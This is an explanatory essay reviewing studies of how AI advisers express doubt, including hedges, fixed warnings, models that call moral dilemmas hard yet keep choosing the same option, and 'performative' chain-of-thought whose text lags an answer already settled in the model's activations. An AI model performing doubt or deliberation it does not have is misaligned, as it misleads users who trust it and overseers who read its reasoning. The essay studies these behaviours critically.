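The second assistant ended its advice about the bookkeeper by urging the woman to be careful. It might also have written "I'm not sure this is right". Both sentences are about the advice and how she should use it. Sympathy is about her feelings, and "I find this hard" is about the adviser's. An adviser can be certain that she should report her friend and still find it painful to say so, or be quite unsure and feel nothing.

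When an AI adviser expresses doubt about an answer, it gives the reader a reason to question that answer, but it can also look more honest, and so be more believable when it expresses no doubt. *Can users trust AI doctors?*, a study of AI health advice, treats perceived honesty and perceived ability as separate judgements. Saying "I'm not sure" might make an adviser seem more honest but less able.

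### Informative and uninformative doubt

Suppose an adviser gives 100 answers, gets 74 right, and expresses doubt about 40 of the 100. In one case, the doubted answers are right 50% of the time and the rest are right 90% of the time. In the other, both groups are right 74% of the time.

| | 40 doubted answers | 60 other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Informative doubt | 20 right, 20 wrong | 54 right, 6 wrong |
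| Uninformative doubt | about 30 right, 10 wrong | about 44 right, 16 wrong |

A user who checked the doubted answers and corrected the mistakes would be left with 6 errors in the first case and about 16 in the second. In the second case, she would have done as well by checking 40 answers at random. The two advisers are right equally often and express doubt equally often, perhaps in the same words, so someone who never learns which answers were right can't tell them apart and may think both are careful.

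### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, an early experiment on doubt in language models' answers, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) deliberately used uninformative expressions of doubt. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them look things up. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot. Four of these answers were right and four were wrong.

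For one group, half the answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half opened with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The answers with these phrases were chosen at random.

| | AI, no doubt | AI, "I'm not sure" | AI, "It's not clear" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Gave the right answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
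| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Willingness to depend on the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

People who read "I'm not sure" agreed with the AI significantly less often than those who saw no expression of doubt, and they got significantly more answers right. The doubt was placed at random, but it probably improved accuracy by prompting people to search the internet. The AI was right only half the time, while people without the AI, who nearly always searched, did much better. In the "I'm not sure" group, people reported doing their own search for 34.1% of doubted answers and 23.0% of the others. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same doubt might well have made their answers worse.

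Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person doubt has a stronger effect than impersonal doubt, because the group that read impersonal doubt did not differ significantly on any measure from the group that read no doubt. But when they compared the two wordings directly, only willingness to depend on the AI differed significantly. The impersonal wording also had the larger effect on the answers it accompanied. In the impersonal group, agreement fell from 84.7% to 70.9% when an answer opened with "It's not clear" or similar. In the first-person group, it fell from 79.5% to 73.4% when an answer opened with "I'm not sure", and that drop was not significant.

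One possible reading is that "I'm not sure" lowers people's opinion of the adviser, which affects all its answers, while "It's not clear" counts mainly against the answer in question. Participants' explanations fit this reading. In the "I'm not sure" group, 20.7% attributed the doubt to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% in the "It's not clear" group, whose members more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information.

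The experiment gives little support to the idea that admitting doubt makes an adviser seem more honest overall. Participants' belief in the AI's trustworthiness hardly changed, but that score averages ratings of ability, goodwill and integrity, so a gain in one could have hidden a loss in another. Some participants were suspicious of the doubt. One thought it was meant "to appear more human, encourage confidence, and appear thoughtful", and another thought it was meant to avoid blame for mistakes.

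A few people take doubt as a sign of honesty. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a survey of 52 people, quotes one who felt more confident in AI information because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. The survey's ratings can't show how common this reaction is, because participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, and at most 3.40 when there was one.

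### Matching the words to the model's confidence

Expressing doubt is most useful on the answers most likely to be wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether models had the information to identify those answers and whether that information reached users. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen answer, which users normally don't see. The 301 participants read questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

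The researchers then measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.6. On multiple-choice questions, they also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. The informative adviser in the example above would score 0.75 (counting ties as half), so these older models already had enough information to express doubt about as well as that adviser.

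In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. People's confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with explanation length, although longer explanations made people no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

These phrases appeared regardless of the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements in which the phrase matched the model's confidence, with "I am not sure" for low confidence and "I am sure" for high. In these judgements, people's estimates were much closer to the truth and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Participants had no chance to learn that the wording was reliable, so people who used a consistently honest assistant for months might judge its answers even better.

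Knowing which answers were doubtful did not help participants answer the questions themselves. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. These participants had no specialist knowledge, whereas the people in the medical experiment could search the web, so expressions of doubt seem to improve decisions only when users have a better source of answers.

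The choice of phrase also affects how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 84% when it began "It's most likely", the same as for "I am sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, but the gap between the first phrase and the others is far too large to be chance. A model that wrote "most likely" to signal a real chance of error would have persuaded people about as well as one that claimed to be sure.

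*But it sounded confident*, a study of medical chatbots, similarly found that people rated answers as confident whether the wording was firm or tentative. One of the tentative answers began "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration". But for serious problems such as a child's high fever, people were less willing to follow the advice than their ratings of its confidence would suggest. They may have been judging the risk for themselves.

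Giving reasons for an AI's doubt may add little to the effect of expressing it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people felt less confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was low, but explaining the uncertainty had no detectable effect on their confidence or on how much they said they relied on the AI.

In ordinary use, a model's hedges are a poor guide to its confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which the two often failed to match. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which models stated an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. It also describes a 2025 study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. If current models still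 do this, a frightened user would get less help with uncertainty than a calm one who asked the same question.

In the public chatbot records that Biswas and Lin studied, users were more likely both to question and to dispute an answer that contained words of uncertainty. Of the eleven features the researchers examined, only uncertainty was linked more strongly to questions such as "Are you sure?" than to outright disagreement, and the difference was slight. The records can't show that the words caused these responses, because models may hedge on topics that people would have questioned anyway.

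### Warnings under every answer

Many chatbots display a fixed line such as "AI can make mistakes" under the conversation. This is like the adviser in the example voicing doubt about all 100 answers, so it can't help anyone decide which to check. It could still make people more careful in general.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, found no sign that a prominent warning reduces reliance on ChatGPT. They asked 186 medical students to choose between two diagnoses in each of three deliberately ambiguous cases. The students then read an argument for the other diagnosis, supposedly from ChatGPT, and could change their answer. They switched 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. Because switching was rare in both conditions, the warning had little room to reduce reliance. The result is also compatible with anything from the warning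 halving the odds of switching to more than doubling them, so "fail" in the title is a little strong.

A fixed reminder did better in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), in which about 400 people answered questions, read advice from GPT-4o, half of it deliberately wrong, and answered again. For one group, the advice always ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". On logic questions from the American law school admission test, this group followed good advice 71% of the time, compared with 66% without the reminder, and resisted bad advice 56% of the time, compared with 44%.

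It is hard to see how an identical sentence on every answer could help people tell good advice from bad. The researchers suggest that the sentence interrupted a habit of going along with the AI, but it added little to the time people spent on the advice and didn't significantly improve their final answers. It also had no clear benefit when people estimated quantities, such as the number of chickpeas in a picture. The main result was only just significant (p = 0.04) and was one of many comparisons, so it may not replicate.

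Longer warnings can reduce trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu et al., 2026) compared the usual one-line warning with a set of cards that described particular risks, each with an example of a faulty health conversation. All 500 participants then saw the same five chatbot conversations about health. Average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 out of 5 among those who had seen only the one-line warning and 2.73 among those who had read the cards (d = −0.45). Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about AI in general.

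The cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI, which was their other aim. Confidence was rated 3.97 with the usual line and 3.85 with the cards, a non-significant difference. People who knew more about AI felt more confident after reading the cards, while those who knew less mainly lost trust. The cards also reduced people's preference for chatbots over web search for medical questions, but not for emotional company. If people turn to an assistant with a moral problem partly for company, a warning about errors may not discourage them.

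One of the groups of ratings that fell included the AI's honesty. This doesn't settle whether caution makes an adviser look honest, because the warning came from the researchers. An assistant that volunteers its own weaknesses might get some credit for candour. The cards also required much more attention than a line of small print, since participants had to rate each one and write a short reflection.

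"Consult a professional" is a different kind of caution because it recommends an action. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 replies from 41 models to questions about mental health. Of these replies, 85% recommended seeing a professional, and 11% stated that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. The recommendation to see a professional appeared in 95% of replies when the question came from a patient or a carer, and in 66% when the same case came from a clinician.

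This caution depends heavily on who is asking. That is partly sensible, since a clinician is already a professional. But a patient who reads it in 95% of replies can't use it to tell an urgent problem from a minor one. The audit counted these cautions but didn't test whether anyone followed them, and the experiments on warnings tested a different message, a reminder that AI makes mistakes.

For the woman at the charity, a suggestion to see an employment lawyer might be the most useful sentence in the reply, because she could act on it, unlike a warning to "be careful." A lawyer could tell her whether she has a duty to report the theft and whether the law protects her if she does. The suggestion would help her more if it gave that reason, because she could then see that it applied to her case.

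### Doubt about a moral question

A moral question may have no single correct answer, so researchers can't always test an AI's expressions of doubt by comparing them with how often the AI is right. Doubt can still be informative if it varies with something else they can measure.

One possible test of an assistant's doubt is whether it matches disagreement among informed people. Researchers could describe a hundred dilemmas to people who know the relevant facts, such as charity trustees, and record how they divide. The assistant's doubt would be informative if it appeared mostly on the dilemmas that split them. The result would depend on who was on the panel, and a large majority can be wrong, but users would at least learn whether sensible people differ about cases like theirs.

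Doubt could also reflect missing facts. The advice to report the friend might depend on whether the director had approved the payments. Researchers can test this by asking once with the payments approved and once without, and seeing whether the advice changes. If it does, "I would advise differently if the director approved these payments" is an accurate statement of doubt, and the woman can resolve that doubt by finding out whether the director approved them.

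The third possibility is that the model expresses more doubt when the question is more open for it. Researchers can test this by making small changes to the wording, such as "my friend" to "a friend of mine", and checking whether the verdict changes. The earlier calculation with 100 answers also works here, counting verdicts that stay the same instead of answers that are right. Doubt is a useful guide to stability if the verdict changes in 20 of the 40 dilemmas where the model expressed doubt and in 6 of the other 60, but not if it changes in about 26% of both groups.

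A missing fact, disagreement among informed people, and a verdict that changes with the wording of the question can each occur without the others. A model may give the same verdict every time on a question that divides informed people, or waver on one where nearly all of them agree. A bare "I'm not sure" doesn't show which of the three applies, though each calls for a different response. If a fact is missing, the user should look for it, and if informed people disagree, they could talk to someone on each side. If the verdict changes with the wording, the user should give it little weight and judge the reasons for themselves.

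## Models that call a dilemma hard and keep choosing the same way

One way to check a phrase like "I find this hard" is to give a model the same dilemma many times. If it calls the choice hard every time but always picks the same option, the struggle may look like an act. In *Crocodile Tears*, published in *AI and Ethics* in April 2026, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu reach roughly that conclusion about four models, which they describe as "appearing to agonize over decisions" that nearly always favour the same values. The pattern in the models' choices is real, but the paper's own figures fit a more charitable explanation about as well.

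### Three kinds of trade-off

The experiment uses a protocol that the psychologists Martin Hanselmann and Carmen Tanner designed for human participants. It relies on the idea of a sacred value, such as human life, that people think nobody should give up for money or convenience.

In one dilemma, the head of a global company faces criticism over poor working conditions in a Chinese factory and over pollution from the company's factories. Management has approved measures against both problems, but the budget covers only one. This is a *tragic* trade-off, because either choice sacrifices a sacred value. If the alternative to worker safety is higher production and profit, the trade-off is *taboo*, because a sacred value competes with an ordinary one, and most people think the answer is obvious. A *routine* trade-off involves only ordinary values, as in a choice between a job with better pay and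 one with a shorter commute.

Students in Zurich who answered these questions rated the tragic trade-offs hardest (4.64 out of 7), followed by the routine ones (3.77) and the taboo ones (3.11).

In April 2025 Hubbard and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.2 90B, running each model 15 times in fresh conversations. Each run included one trade-off of each kind. The model marked its choice on a scale from 1 (clearly option 1) to 7 (clearly option 2), then answered five questions about how difficult the decision was. Newer models have since superseded all four, which Kidd himself calls "now outdated" in the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026).

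| | Tragic | Taboo | Routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty (1–7) | 4.69 | 2.30 | 4.93 |
| Average choice (4 = undecided) | 2.65 | 1.48 | 3.45 |
| Runs favouring option 1 | 52 | 60 | 26 |
| Runs at the midpoint | 6 | 0 | 31 |
| Runs favouring option 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Difficulty ratings for the tragic trade-offs ranged from 3.60 for Llama to 5.37 for GPT-4o. In 13 of its 15 runs, GPT-4o ranked the three kinds of trade-off in the same order as people do, but Claude did so only once. Claude rated the choice between two jobs as harder than the tragic trade-offs (5.61 against 4.60).

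### What the 87% counts

The paper's headline figure is that models chose the same option in 87% of tragic trade-offs (52 of 60 runs), pooled over four models and two dilemmas. Some runs used the factory dilemma, and others used one in which a village official must choose between flood protection and job training for unemployed teenagers. "The same option" means worker safety in the factory dilemma and flood protection in the village dilemma. Hubbard and colleagues consider these options similar because both protect people from immediate physical danger.

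Both were also option 1, which the models favoured in every taboo trade-off and in 26 of the 29 routine ones where they took a side. The Zurich experiment had randomised the order of the options, but Hubbard and colleagues report no runs with the order reversed. Some of the agreement could therefore come from a preference for whichever option appears first.

The 87% also counts a slight preference the same as a firm one. The models' average choice in the tragic trade-offs was 2.65, or 1.35 points from the midpoint, compared with 2.52 points from the midpoint in the taboo trade-offs. The Ash Center's press release, *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity — then ignore it*, nevertheless describes the models' choices as "sweeping" and "decisive". Claude's average and spread imply that all 15 of its answers to the tragic trade-offs were 2s or 3s, so it never chose the end of the scale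 that meant "clearly".

The models generally rated trade-offs as easier when their preferences were stronger. Preferences were strongest in the taboo trade-offs, which the models rated easiest, and weakest in the routine ones, which they rated hardest. Claude, DeepSeek and Llama each show this order. GPT-4o is the exception because it rated the tragic trade-offs harder, although its preferences were about equally strong in both.

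So Kidd's description of the models' ambivalence as "purely superficial" seems too strong. But three averages per model are not much evidence. Each model also rated the difficulty just after marking its choice, in the same conversation, so it may have produced a rating that suited the number it had just written.

### How open is an 87/13 split?

*Entropy* measures how unpredictable a choice is. For two options, one of which has probability *p*, it is

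entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

Entropy is 1 bit for a 50/50 split, the maximum with two options, 0.14 bits for a 98/2 split, and 0 for a choice that never varies. The models' 87/13 split has 0.56 bits, which makes their choices more than half as unpredictable as a coin toss, although always guessing option 1 would have been right 87% of the time. Counting the midpoint as a third answer gives 0.67 bits out of a possible 1.58.

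Even this figure is hard to interpret because it pools four models. Claude's answers all favoured option 1, so its choices had an entropy of 0. The eight runs that didn't favour option 1 must have come from the other three models, whose 45 runs together had an entropy of 0.68 bits. The paper doesn't give separate counts for those three, but Llama's answers varied far more than the others', so Llama probably produced many of the eight.

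### A crowd and a single adviser

Hubbard and colleagues contrast the models with people, who they say choose between the two tragic options more or less at random. The students in Zurich did average close to the midpoint, and their individual answers varied widely. But a group's answers can look random even when none of its members is undecided. If 50 people always put workers first and another 50 always put the environment first, the group splits evenly, with an entropy of 1 bit.

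Running one model 15 times is more like asking one person 15 times, with her memory wiped in between. The fair comparison would be with people who answer the same dilemma again after forgetting their first answer, and many of them might well choose the same side each time.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) also compares repeated runs of a model with a human crowd. People and models chose which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. Across 14 cases, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority choice, compared with between 0.2% and 6.2% of answers from the models, each of which ran 60 times. When the researchers offered a coin flip as a third option, the models seldom chose it, and people chose it more often. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) likewise found that models were generally consistent when asked the same moral question repeatedly.

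Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that, in practice, many decisions may come from a single model. That is a good reason to worry about uniform advice. A thousand people who ask their friends about a dilemma like the bookkeeper's will probably hear both answers, but they may hear only one if they all ask the same assistant. This would be a problem even if the assistant never called the dilemma hard, and it doesn't show that an assistant is insincere when it does call it hard.

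### Painful choices and close ones

A person can find a choice hard and still make the same choice every time. In a similar case from the first experiment with the Zurich protocol, about 40 students chose between making a factory safer and keeping a third of its workforce employed. Their average choice was 2.79, nearly as far towards safety as the models' 2.65. Yet they rated the difficulty at 5.52 out of 7, the highest of any dilemma in that experiment.

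"Hard" can mean that giving up the rejected option is a serious loss, or that the decision could have gone either way. Consistent choices are evidence against the second claim but not the first. The difficulty questions in *Crocodile Tears* are mostly about the second, since they cover ambivalence, certainty and the need for more time. This supports Hubbard and colleagues, because a model that always chooses safety has no obvious need for more time.

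Even so, a model can choose consistently when it rates the options as almost equally acceptable. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on moral dilemmas. The models rated how acceptable each of two courses of action was, in separate conversations. Huang subtracted one rating from the other to get a preference, θ, between −1 and 1, and then modelled how often they would choose the first course. Leaving aside the effects of wording, the formula is

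probability of choosing it = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ/*s*)).

The number *s* measures how gradually choices change as the preference changes. It ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 across the models and settings Huang tested. With a slight preference of θ = 0.1, a model with *s* = 0.03 would choose the preferred option 97% of the time, while one with *s* = 0.95 would choose it 53% of the time. Both models rate the options as nearly equal, but only the second would look undecided to researchers counting its choices.

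Hubbard and colleagues have a reply that doesn't depend on what the model feels. In the Ash Center's *Q & A* on the paper, Hubbard argues that the uniform choices point to a "hidden hierarchy of values". Kidd compares the models to a politician who pretends to agonise over competing claims before making a predictable choice. They object that a user who reads that the choice is hard may think the model could have chosen the environment, when a fixed ranking had ruled that out. If people trust an adviser who seems to struggle, as some experiments on human advisers suggest, the model gains that trust through a false impression.

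This complaint is fair if models do rank values in a fixed order. Two dilemmas can't establish that, but other studies offer some evidence. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) found that models consistently put safety above people's autonomy and above transparency. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) found that, in dilemmas from advice forums, models consistently put exploration and personal growth above kindness and connection. The style of models' moral arguments also varies little. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) graded their explanations of six dilemmas by stage of moral development, and the average grade ranged only from 5.28 to 5.61. But equally sophisticated arguments can weigh different considerations, so this doesn't show that the models ignored the details of each case.

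### Varying the stakes

A better test would change the stakes in small steps and see whether the model reports the most difficulty where its choices switch. In the factory dilemma, researchers could keep the number of serious injuries the safety measures prevent at ten a year, while raising the number of people whose drinking water the pollution threatens from 10 to 100,000. At each step, they would run the model about 100 times, using several wordings and both orders of the options. They would ask about difficulty in separate conversations, so the model couldn't match its rating to a choice it had just made.

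The invented figures below show three possible outcomes, with difficulty on a scale from 1 to 7.

| People whose water is at risk | Runs choosing worker safety | Entropy (bits) | Difficulty follows openness | Difficulty follows the cost of the losing option | Difficulty is performed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 100 | 98% | 0.14 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 87% | 0.56 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
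| 5,000 | 50% | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 13% | 0.56 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 2% | 0.14 | 2 | 6 | 5 |

If a model's stated difficulty depends on how undecided it is, the difficulty will peak where its choices split evenly. If it depends on the value of the option given up, it will rise to the same point and then level off, because beyond that point the model gives up the safety measures, whose value stays the same. If the difficulty is performed, it won't vary with the stakes. A model might also choose worker safety at every step, even with 100,000 people's water at risk. That would be much better evidence of a fixed ranking than the same choice in 52 of 60 runs, and any claim that the decision was close would be false.

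Researchers have carried out half of this test on newer models. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, three scenarios with five levels of stakes. In one, a customer support model must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already refused one for budget reasons. The price rises from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. Claude recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large hardly changed their behaviour. GPT-5.4 recommended the upgrade less often at each level up to the fourth, then more often at the fifth.

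The same model can have a switching point in one scenario and a firm rule in another. When a customer asked a financial company how it used personal data, Claude gave a direct answer almost every time, however sensitive the data. Six of the nine models chose each option about half the time in this scenario. A single ranking of values that ignores the amounts at stake describes these results poorly.

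Libert and colleagues studied what models do as agents rather than what they advise. Neither they nor Huang asked the models how difficult the decisions were, so there is still no evidence on whether newer models report the most difficulty on the dilemmas where their choices switch.

### Changing only the wording

Libert and colleagues also wrote each scenario five ways, keeping all numbers and morally relevant facts the same. At one level of stakes, rewording alone changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a given action by 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, the largest such change was more than 50 points.

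Repeating one prompt can't show whether a model would choose the same way if the prompt were reworded. Hubbard and colleagues gave every model exactly the same text, so a model that chose safety 15 times out of 15 might have chosen the environment after a small rewording. Its choice would then be quite open, even though its answers looked settled. This possibility makes it less certain that the model's expressed struggle was false, but it gives users another reason to be wary of the advice.

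The wording of a yes-or-no question can also affect a model's advice. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models with a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models favoured inaction more than people did, and they tended to answer "no" even when rephrasing the question reversed what "no" meant (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The pattern also appeared in everyday dilemmas from an online forum. An assistant with this bias could answer "no" both when the woman at the charity asks whether to report her friend and when she asks whether to keep quiet.

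Cheung and colleagues found these biases in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 but not in the version trained only to predict text. This suggests that the biases come from the training that turns a model into an assistant.

Huang separated several causes of this inconsistency by asking models whether they approved or opposed a course of action, and by listing either "yes" or "no" first. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards whichever answer was listed last. Letting it reason first removed most of the combined effect. GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no bias towards either word, but it favored approving verdicts, even when the options were just A and B.

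These effects were largest when a model rated the two courses about equally acceptable, and disappeared when it clearly preferred one. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found something similar in 2,939 accounts of personal conflicts. The more a model's verdict on the same account varied across repeated runs, the more often a change to the account reversed the verdict. Repeating a question therefore gives some indication of how open it is, but researchers also need to reword it.

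People asking for advice seldom demand a yes or a no, and this may help them. When Huang let models state their decisions in their own words, the models committed to one course of action in 97.5% of responses, and these decisions agreed well with their separate ratings. But open-ended answers don't protect against changes in how the user tells the story, and Huang did not vary this.

### Stating the weights

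Hubbard and colleagues recommend that models answering moral questions explain their reasoning, the trade-offs and "the weights they are assigning to different values". They also suggest a simpler remedy, in which the model tells users that the question is morally ambiguous and gives no recommendation. That would prevent a false impression of struggle, but the woman at the charity would not get the advice she came for.

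Stated weights would help her only if they matched how the model chooses, and two papers give reason to doubt that they would. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that ten models reported on a questionnaire with their choices in concrete scenarios. The average correlation was 0.32. People did little better, at 0.41, so the low figure may partly reflect how hard values are to measure. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) found that models' priorities changed when they moved from abstract questions to concrete conflicts. Benevolence became more important in all ten models, while conformity became less important in nine. A statement that safety gets 60% of the weight and the environment 40% may therefore be another display, one that looks more precise than "I find this hard" but is no more closely tied to the model's choices.

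Developers could instead measure where a model's choices switch and publish the results. In the invented example, they could report that the model puts worker safety first until pollution threatens the water of about 5,000 people, and how much that number changes with the wording. Users could then compare the switching point with their own view.

The assistant could do something similar in its reply to the woman. If tests showed that it nearly always advises reporting theft from a charity, it could tell her so and add that she may lose a friend by following the advice. That would acknowledge that the choice may hurt her without suggesting that the assistant had nearly recommended the opposite.

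## Reasoning that goes on after the answer is settled

Repeating a dilemma many times shows how often a model's verdict changes, but not when the model settles on a verdict within a single run. Suppose the woman at the charity reads five paragraphs of visible thinking that go back and forth between her friend and the donors, followed by advice to report the theft. The model might have been undecided until the fifth paragraph, or nearly certain to recommend reporting before it wrote the first.

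In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these two situations apart. They call reasoning *performative* when a model is already strongly confident in its final answer but keeps writing as if it were not. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, whose internal workings outsiders can inspect, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

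### Predicting the answer from an unfinished chain

The researchers used three methods to predict a model's final answer from the beginning of its chain of thought. One was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute as it processes text). They trained the probe on chains cut off at random points, each labeled with the letter the model eventually chose. On MMLU, it predicted R1's final letter 88% of the time, averaged over all points in the chain. To do this it had to combine information from the whole text so far, since a simpler probe that read one position at a time was right 32% of the time. A probe trained on random letters did no better than chance, so the first probe was probably reading an answer already present in the activations, not solving the questions itself.

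In *forced answering*, which needs no classifier, the researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted text that ended it and began an answer, and recorded how likely the model was to give each of the four answer letters.

For the last method, a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text so far. It was told to infer which letter the first model was leaning towards, without solving the question, and to reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign. When the probe and the forced answers predict the final letter long before Gemini can, the first model is leaning towards an answer that its text doesn't yet show.

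One MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted R1's answer with over 90% confidence before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. On a question about Python, R1 first favoured an answer that suited an older version of the language. At the 38th step, its text mentioned the difference between versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

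### Recall questions and hard science questions

The first pattern was common on MMLU, where the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start and the reader became as accurate only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

Boppana and colleagues summarise this difference with a *performativity rate*, which compares how quickly the two methods improve over a chain. In an invented example, if the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% while the reader's rises from 30% to 90%, the gains are 0.10 and 0.60, and the rate is about 0.50. A rate near zero means the text reveals the answer about as fast as the model arrives at it.

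| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answers compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's rate of 0.417 doesn't mean 41.7% of its reasoning was performed. Part of the lag may come from the reader, which was instructed to be cautious about guessing early. But the same instructions applied to both sets of questions, so they can hardly explain the contrast. That contrast was much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose rate on the hard questions was still about half its rate on MMLU. The probe had been trained only on MMLU and predicted GPT-OSS's answers to the science questions less well, but forced answering, which needs no training, gave a similar result.

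R1 also writes some unnecessary text on hard questions, despite its low rate there. When the researchers stopped R1 once the probe was 80% confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer, they kept 97% of R1's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond and cut the text by half. On MMLU, a 95% threshold kept the same share of accuracy and cut the text by 68%.

Larger models tended to settle on an answer earlier. Boppana and colleagues compared R1, which has 671 billion parameters, with four smaller models from the same family on MMLU. The probe predicted R1's answers well almost immediately. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. The three sizes in between differed little. A likely explanation is that small models have to work out answers that large ones can recall. If so, the same question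 can produce real reasoning in one model and performative reasoning in another, and questions that were hard for R1 may not be hard for its successors.

### When "wait" is not theatre

The same paper has evidence that second thoughts are often genuine. The researchers used Gemini to mark the steps where a model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered, typically with words such as "Wait" or "Hmm". They then separated out the MMLU chains in which the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. If the second thoughts were only for show, they should have been just as common in these chains as in the others.

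Second thoughts were about half as common in the confident chains as in the rest. R1 had 0.020 per step in the confident chains and 0.045 in the rest, and GPT-OSS had 0.053 and 0.096. A user who sees R1 reconsider therefore has some reason to think that its answer was not yet settled.

The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the model's internal confidence. Judging by the overall rates, roughly 85% of R1's second thoughts and 90% of GPT-OSS's came from the less confident chains. But those chains also contained most of the steps, and a chain counted as less confident if the probe's confidence fell below 90% even once, which need not be a large shift. Some second thoughts also appeared in chains where it never fell below 90%.

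The link with second thoughts holds across whole responses but is inconsistent at the level of single steps. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's confidence as at other times. This was not true on GPQA-Diamond, and the results changed substantially with the length of the window and the size of shift that counted as large. So a chain full of "wait" suggests that the model was unsure at some point, but a particular "wait" doesn't show that its answer was changing at that moment.

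### A study of single steps

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, examined single steps more closely, using nine open models and seven sets of reasoning problems. They converted the model's activations after each step directly into probabilities for the next word, using the *logit lens* rather than a trained probe, and recorded the probability of the correct answer. They counted the model as committed when this probability exceeded 0.3, then checked whether the text had stated the correct answer yet.

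Commitment and text agreed on 61.9% of steps, meaning that the model had both committed to an answer and stated it in the text, or had done neither. The researchers sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types. The most common, at 58.0%, was one they called a *confabulated step*, in which the written reasoning continues but the probability of the correct answer hardly changes.

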